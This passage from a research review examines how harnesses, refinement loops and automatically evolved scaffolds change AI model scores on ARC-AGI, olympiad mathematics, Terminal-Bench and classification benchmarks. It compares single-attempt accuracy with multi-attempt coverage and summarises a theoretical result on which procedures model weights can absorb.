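OpenAI and Rodionov both ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the public games, so their results roughly show how much each kind of aid contributed. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with its memory restored, 89.6% as a general coding agent and 97.9% with game-specific procedures. The largest gain, 51 points, came when the model was given a shell, Python and files. Rodionov's agent also received pictures of each frame and prompts to keep going, so the tools may not account for the whole gain. Still, having a workspace where it could run code and save files seems to have helped the model far more than instructions on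 how to use that workspace.

Harnesses of this kind can also help a stronger model more than a weaker one. Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes a harness called Prime that keeps a running programming session and outside storage. On the public games, Prime scored 95.5% with Claude Opus 5 and 25.7% with OpenAI's Terra, so Terra gained at most 25.7 points. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 30.2% for Opus 5 in the official test. This suggests that Opus 5 gained around 65 points, although the official test used other games.

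### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

The previous version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, uses static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver can easily check a proposed rule, because a correct one has to reproduce all the example pairs.

A refinement loop exploits this by having the model propose a rule, often as a program, which the software tests on the examples. The model then revises the rule based on the errors, and the cycle repeats until every example comes out right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the emergence of such loops the defining theme of 2025. The loop adds no information about the rule, because the examples are already in the puzzle, but it gives the model a dependable way to detect errors.

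The best-known loop came from the start-up Poetiq. On Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the score from 31% to 54%, as ARC Prize (2025) verified, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq's scaffold was then both more accurate and cheaper than Google's built-in mode for longer reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had reached 45% at $77 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

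Its lead over unaided models lasted only days. ARC Prize published the verified result on 5 December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 by itself, at its highest effort setting, scored 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle. That is about the same accuracy as the verified result for a sixteenth of the cost. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, according to IntuitionLabs.

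But the loop still worked on the newer model. Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder. That score is for the public puzzles, which ARC Prize considers close in difficulty to the semi-private ones. The gain was therefore about 22 points, compared with 23 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two gains were nearly equal in log-odds (0.98 and 0.96). Poetiq had changed its prompts and code in the meantime, so the scaffolds were not quite the same.

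Since then, unaided models have left little room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize had expected refinement to move "behind the API", into the providers' own models. Training models to check and revise their own reasoning probably explains part of the rise.

Familiarity probably explains another part. Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by name while solving a puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The names matched the benchmark's usual colour code, so the model's training data evidently included such puzzles. A scaffold can add less when the puzzles are familiar, as with memorised coding tasks.

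### The olympiad pipeline

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a similar loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that each require a proof. There are no example pairs to test a proof against, so the model has to judge its own work.

The model first writes a solution and tries to improve it. The prompt requires it to state whether the solution is complete or partial, so that it can report a gap instead of leaving it unstated. Another prompt then has the same model grade the proof strictly, line by line, and list errors and unjustified steps. The model revises the proof to address this list, and the grading repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes several checks in a row.

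The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, enough for a gold medal. Without it, the same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, even with the best of 32 attempts selected. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gain of 45 to 62 percentage points. The pipeline had no search tool or proof-checking software, so this is one of the clearest cases of procedure helping models that already had the knowledge they needed.

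The gain was smallest for GPT-5, the model with the best baseline. But with the pipeline, all three models solved five problems and failed on the sixth, so a better baseline necessarily meant a smaller gain. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-5 used the pipeline less effectively than the other models.

Meanwhile, providers had built comparable abilities into their own systems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their experimental reasoning models had each solved five of the six problems. The models matched the pipeline without an outside scaffold, though how much computation they used is unknown. A year later, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for decades. Rerunning the 2025 problems on a current model would not measure the pipeline's remaining value well, because the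 solutions have been online since the contest.

### Did the gains vanish or move to harder tasks?

Models now score so high on the original tasks that little room for gain remains. Even if a scaffold kept multiplying the odds of success by the same factor, its largest gains in percentage points would move to harder tasks. Poetiq's loop multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's odds of success by 2.6. The same multiplier would raise a model's success rate from 40% to 63%, but from 95.8% only to 98.3%, and from 1% only to 2.6%. The gain in points is largest on tasks that the model solves about half the time, and those tasks get harder as models improve.

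GPT-6 scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 unaided, so no scaffold could add more than 5 points there, while on ARC-AGI-3 the adapter added 36 points. However, the adapter restores memory, whereas Poetiq's loop checks answers, so the adapter's gain doesn't prove that Poetiq's kind of scaffold would also help on ARC-AGI-3.

Better evidence comes from following one kind of scaffold across models. The gain from Poetiq's loop, measured in log-odds, did not shrink from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2, and Rodionov's procedures removed a larger share of the shortfall with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. But each comparison covers only two models, and both use puzzles with quick, reliable feedback. The olympiad pipeline would be a harder test, because the model grades its own work. A study could compare the pipeline with repeated attempts, using the same number of tokens for each, on recent unsolved problems that a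 current model proves about half the time.

ARC-AGI-3 is itself nearly saturated, with ARC Prize listing GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. ARC Prize does not name the harness in this list, but the entry for GPT-6 matches its adapter score, so the other scores may also be adapter results. Scores for the same models in the Standard harness would show whether they still need the adapter.

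## Harnesses improved automatically: better use or wider ability

People wrote nearly all the harnesses discussed so far, but coding agents can now write and revise them too, sometimes with large gains in benchmark scores. Such a harness might let a model solve problems it could never solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it already solved some of the time. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "expansion" and the second "elicitation". If a harness provides only elicitation, a better model that often solves the same problems without it has less to gain.

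### How the search works

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. A coding agent, called the proposer, reads a folder with the code, scores and transcripts of every harness tried so far. It looks for the causes of failures and writes a new harness. Software tests this harness on a set of tasks and adds the results to the folder, and the cycle repeats. The model that does the tasks stays the same throughout. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

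In a text-classification experiment, the median harness scored 50.0% when the proposer could read the transcripts and 34.6% when it saw only the code and scores.

One search on Terminal-Bench 2, the set of command-line tasks, began with a good hand-built harness. The first two candidates each fixed a suspected bug but also rewrote the prompt, and they scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the original. The proposer identified the new prompt as the likely cause and tried the bug fixes without it, which cut the loss to 1.1 points. Three more changes also lowered the score. The seventh candidate, the best up to that point, kept the old code and added one command that runs before the model's first turn and lists the available files, programming languages and memory. The model could have found this information itself, but would usually have spent two to four turns doing so.

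In the final test, the harness found by the search scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built one. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. However, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test, so the harness may be partly fitted to those tasks.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, kept the search and test tasks separate. They split a revised version of the same benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the test score was 63.2% with either the starting harness or the evolved one. A test this small could miss a gain of a few points, but it showed no sign of a large one.

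They also compared the search with simply trying again. When the models attempted every task once with each of five successive versions of the harness, at least one attempt succeeded on 79.0% of tasks. With five attempts using the unchanged starting harness, the figure was 82.0%. So on these tasks, revising the harness did not widen the range of problems the models could solve.

The results were very different on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where an agent revised its harness while playing and got continual feedback from the game. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, revising the whole harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3% to 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive frames. Scores rose partly because the agents solved more and partly because they used fewer actions. Opus 4.8, which started with the higher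 score, gained twice as many points as Terra, so there is no sign here that the gains shrink as models become more capable.

These harnesses were fitted to individual games, though, and nobody expected them to work on others. They are more like notes and tools built up during a task than a better general design for agents.

### How the average can rise while coverage falls

A benchmark's usual score is the average success rate on one attempt, or pass@1. To measure coverage, researchers run each task many times and estimate pass@k (at least one success in k attempts). If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate is

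pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no success. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has six easy tasks and four hard ones. With the old harness, a model solves each easy task 50% of the time and each hard task 5%. A new harness makes the model follow a fixed routine that raises its success rate on the easy tasks to 90% but prevents the unusual step that the hard tasks need.

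| Attempts per task | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 82.4% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 60.0% |

The new harness is much better for someone who gets one attempt, but the old one is better with at least four attempts and a way to check which of them worked. Coverage also matters for absorption, because training a model on successful transcripts requires at least one success on each kind of problem.

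### What repeated sampling found

Kim and colleagues ran *Meta-Harness* for 20 rounds, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer and up to two candidates per round. They compared each model using the optimised harness with the same model using the original harness, and with a stronger system using the original harness. The stronger system was GPT-OSS-120B for GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B for Qwen3-8B, and, for GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, the same model at high effort.

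GPT-OSS-20B worked on three classification benchmarks, identifying diseases from symptoms (Symptom2Disease), criminal charges from case descriptions (LawBench), and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product (USPTO). Both harnesses could use the same labelled examples, so the optimised one differed mainly in how it chose and presented them.

| Benchmark | Attempts | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, original harness |
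|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

On LawBench, the optimised harness put the small model 16 points ahead of the large one on a single attempt, but the large model was ahead with 11 or more attempts. Most of the small model's gain came from better use of ability it already had, since 21.0 of the 25.1 points came from cases that it solved at least once with each of the two harnesses. It also solved seven cases for the first time and stopped solving four that it had solved before.

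When Kim and colleagues optimised a harness for GPT-OSS-120B, its single-attempt score on LawBench rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, while its coverage over 64 attempts went from 60% to 59%. The larger model's single-attempt score rose less than the smaller one's, both in percentage points and in log-odds (0.49 against 1.22). This fits the claim that gains from scaffolding shrink as models improve, but it comes from only one benchmark with 100 test cases.

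Coverage over 64 attempts is a poor measure of ability on some of these tests. Symptom2Disease has 22 possible diagnoses, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 95% of the time, about as often as the model's answers did with either harness. Kim and colleagues compare the harnesses with random guessing at four and eight attempts but not at 64. Both harnesses do much better than chance at four and eight. A small fall in coverage at 64 attempts on this benchmark may mean only that the model's answers became less varied.

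The loss was clearer when they applied the optimised harness, unchanged, to three new classification benchmarks. Compared with the original harness, it slightly raised the single-attempt score on two of them but lowered coverage over eight attempts by 3 and 5 points. On the third, Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers, coverage over eight attempts fell from 91.1% to 80.1%.

The harness's code explains some of these failures. If a benchmark has at least 30 short labels, the harness uses a prompt that allows several labels in one answer. This suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but every Banking77 question has only one correct label. When a customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model gave the right label and a wrong one.

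### Hard tasks and better searches

Kim and colleagues also tested tasks that require the agent to gather information or act. On HotpotQA, the set of multi-step Wikipedia questions, an optimised harness lifted Qwen3-8B above Qwen3-32B in overall single-attempt accuracy. On the hard questions, this harness had a higher success rate than the original but lower coverage over 128 attempts, as in the invented example.

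That harness could make more model calls and searches than the original. Under equal limits, coverage of the hard questions was 70.7% with the original harness, 70.7% to 73.2% with the optimised ones, and 78.0% with Qwen3-32B. There were 41 hard questions, so the optimised harnesses gained at most one question and stayed at least two behind the larger model.

The researchers then ran a new search with more hard questions. The single-attempt success rate on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but coverage remained at 73.2%. This is good evidence that the search improved the use of the model's existing ability without widening it, although it covered only one kind of harness.

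Coverage did widen on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps. Within 128 attempts, the model solved 82.5% of the hard tasks with the original harness and 88.9% to 92.1% with the optimised ones. It also reached 92.1% with the original harness and high reasoning effort. The better harness apparently increased the share of tasks the model could solve about as much as longer reasoning did.

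A HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* shows how a change in procedure can let a model find a fact it had been missing. The original and optimised harnesses had the same search tool. The original repeated the question as its second search, so in 128 attempts it never reached the necessary article on George Litto and answered that the producer was not mentioned. The optimised harness used its second search to look up the linking item it had just identified. It reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

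Averaged over three searches per benchmark, the optimised harness's lead over the original shrank as the number of attempts grew. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that the harness widened the model's ability. With enough attempts, a model will succeed at any task it solves occasionally, so even a harness that doubled the odds on every task would lose most of its lead. The failure to overtake a stronger system on hard tasks is more informative.

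### Which parts of an evolved harness helped

Most of these experiments compare whole harnesses, but Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested the parts of one separately. They started with GPT-5.4 and a harness that offered only a shell. Ten rounds of search on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added each evolved part by itself to the starting harness.

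| Part added | What it contained | All tasks | Change in points | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A plain shell | 69.7% | | 51.7% |
| Memory | 12 lessons from earlier runs | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% |
| Tools | A shell that shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% |
| Middleware | Code that forces a check before the agent finishes | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% |
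| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% |

The three helpful parts gained 11.1 points in total when tested separately, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by 10 points. Lin, Liu and colleagues found that several parts pushed the agent to check its work, so together they used up turns on repeated checks.

The memory may have helped more than the system prompt because it recorded specific lessons, while the system prompt gave general advice that GPT-5.4 probably knew already. Both are text that the model reads, so a difference between code and prompts wouldn't explain the gap. But the specific lessons came from the same tasks that the researchers used for the final scores, so they may help less on other tasks. One task counts for 1.1 points, so the effects of the middleware and the system prompt were about two tasks each.

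Wang and colleagues used this search method, without its step of looking up existing designs, when they found no average gain on new tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues moved their finished harness to SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues, where it solved 75.6% compared with 75.2% for the starting harness. The clearer benefit was that it used 12% fewer tokens.

### Do stronger models gain less?

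Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, gave six models harnesses that changed as the models worked through a series of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, another model wrote "skills", short procedures the agent can load when needed. The table shows the best gain from three skill-writing models, which somewhat overstates the gains. The log-odds are calculated from the scores.

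| Model | Starting score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 0.14 |

In the results of Lin, Wu and colleagues, the weakest model gained about as much in log-odds as the middling ones, and the three Claude models gained far less. The researchers conclude that middling models gain most and that strong ones gain less because they are near the ceiling, but a ceiling at 100% doesn't explain why the Claude models gained less in log-odds. The Claude models may already have learned the procedures that the skills describe. They also come from a different company and differ from the others in many ways, which could also explain their smaller gains.

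The pattern was weaker on the other two benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools, GPT-OSS-120B gained the most, 7.0 points. The Claude models gained 3.2 to 3.6, and Qwen3-32B gained only 1.0. SkillsBench, a set of tasks built around written procedures, showed no steady trend. Opus and Qwen3-32B both gained 5.8 points, and Haiku gained 15.1.

Weak models often failed to use the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those. Opus loaded one in 96% of its runs and followed it in 76% of those. But which model wrote the updates hardly mattered. The average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and a 9-billion-parameter model's updates helped about as much as Opus's.

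### Able to do each step but not the whole

Further training cannot replace every scaffold, even if stronger models gain less from scaffolds because they have learned the procedures. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that a model that can perform every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure in its weights.

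Their example is finding a path through a network, such as a town with one-way streets. The input is a table that shows, for every pair of junctions, whether a street leads directly from one to the other. The question is whether a driver can get from a start S to a destination T.

A simple harness can answer this by asking the model only about single streets. It keeps a list of the junctions reached so far and asks which new junctions can be reached from them by a single street. If S leads to A and B, A leads to C, and C leads to T, the harness finds A and B in the first round, C in the second and T in the third. In a town with N junctions, it needs at most N² questions, each of which only requires looking up an entry in the table.

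Without the harness, the model gets the whole table and must answer directly or after a short chain of thought. By the theorem, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly this way for every town, whatever its training. Each layer performs its operations in parallel, so a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. But the paths get longer as towns get larger. The table contains the answer, so the information bound on thinking without search is not the obstacle here.

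The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model calculates with limited numerical precision, and its size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Such a model can compute only what circuits of constant depth can compute, a class called TC⁰.
- Some problems in the class NL lie outside TC⁰. NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Finding a path is among the hardest of them, so a TC⁰ method for it would give one for all of NL. Most theorists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.
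- The chain of thought grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. There are then few enough possible chains for a shallow circuit to check them all at once.

The last assumption is very restrictive. For a town with 1,000 junctions, the table has a million entries. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the chain could be some fixed multiple of 20 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. With a long enough chain, a model could write out the harness's list of junctions and do the search itself.

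### What this means for absorption

The theorem shows that training cannot absorb every scaffold into a model of the same depth that answers with little reasoning. It does not rule out absorption by a deeper model or one that reasons for longer, and experiments by Gai and colleagues suggest that both can help. They trained small "student" models to imitate transcripts of a model inside a harness. On bracket-matching and box-pushing puzzles, students the same size as the original model performed well below the harness. Larger students narrowed the gap and sometimes outperformed the harness. On 20-step arithmetic problems, students that wrote out at least 19 steps matched the harness.

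In a more realistic test, Gai and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. A harness that called the model 85 times and merged the solutions in a tree scored 43.6%, while a same-size student trained on transcripts levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter student overtook the harness, but it was probably already better at mathematics, so its score doesn't show how much of the procedure it learned.

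These experiments show that imitation failed, but not that the theorem explains why. The students learned only by copying transcripts, whereas reinforcement learning also lets a model find its own way to the answer. Some of the harnesses also had a checker that was always correct, and the students had no such checker.

The theorem can't show that any current model has reached such a limit on real work either. Under the theorem, a model must fail on some inputs as they grow, but those inputs may be rare or too large to arise in practice. It also doesn't show that developers have to design the procedure. A coding agent with a shell could write a path-finding program or keep the list of junctions in a file, much as the Kaggle agents directed their own searches. The model would then supply the procedure itself, but it would still need a harness to run the program and store the file.
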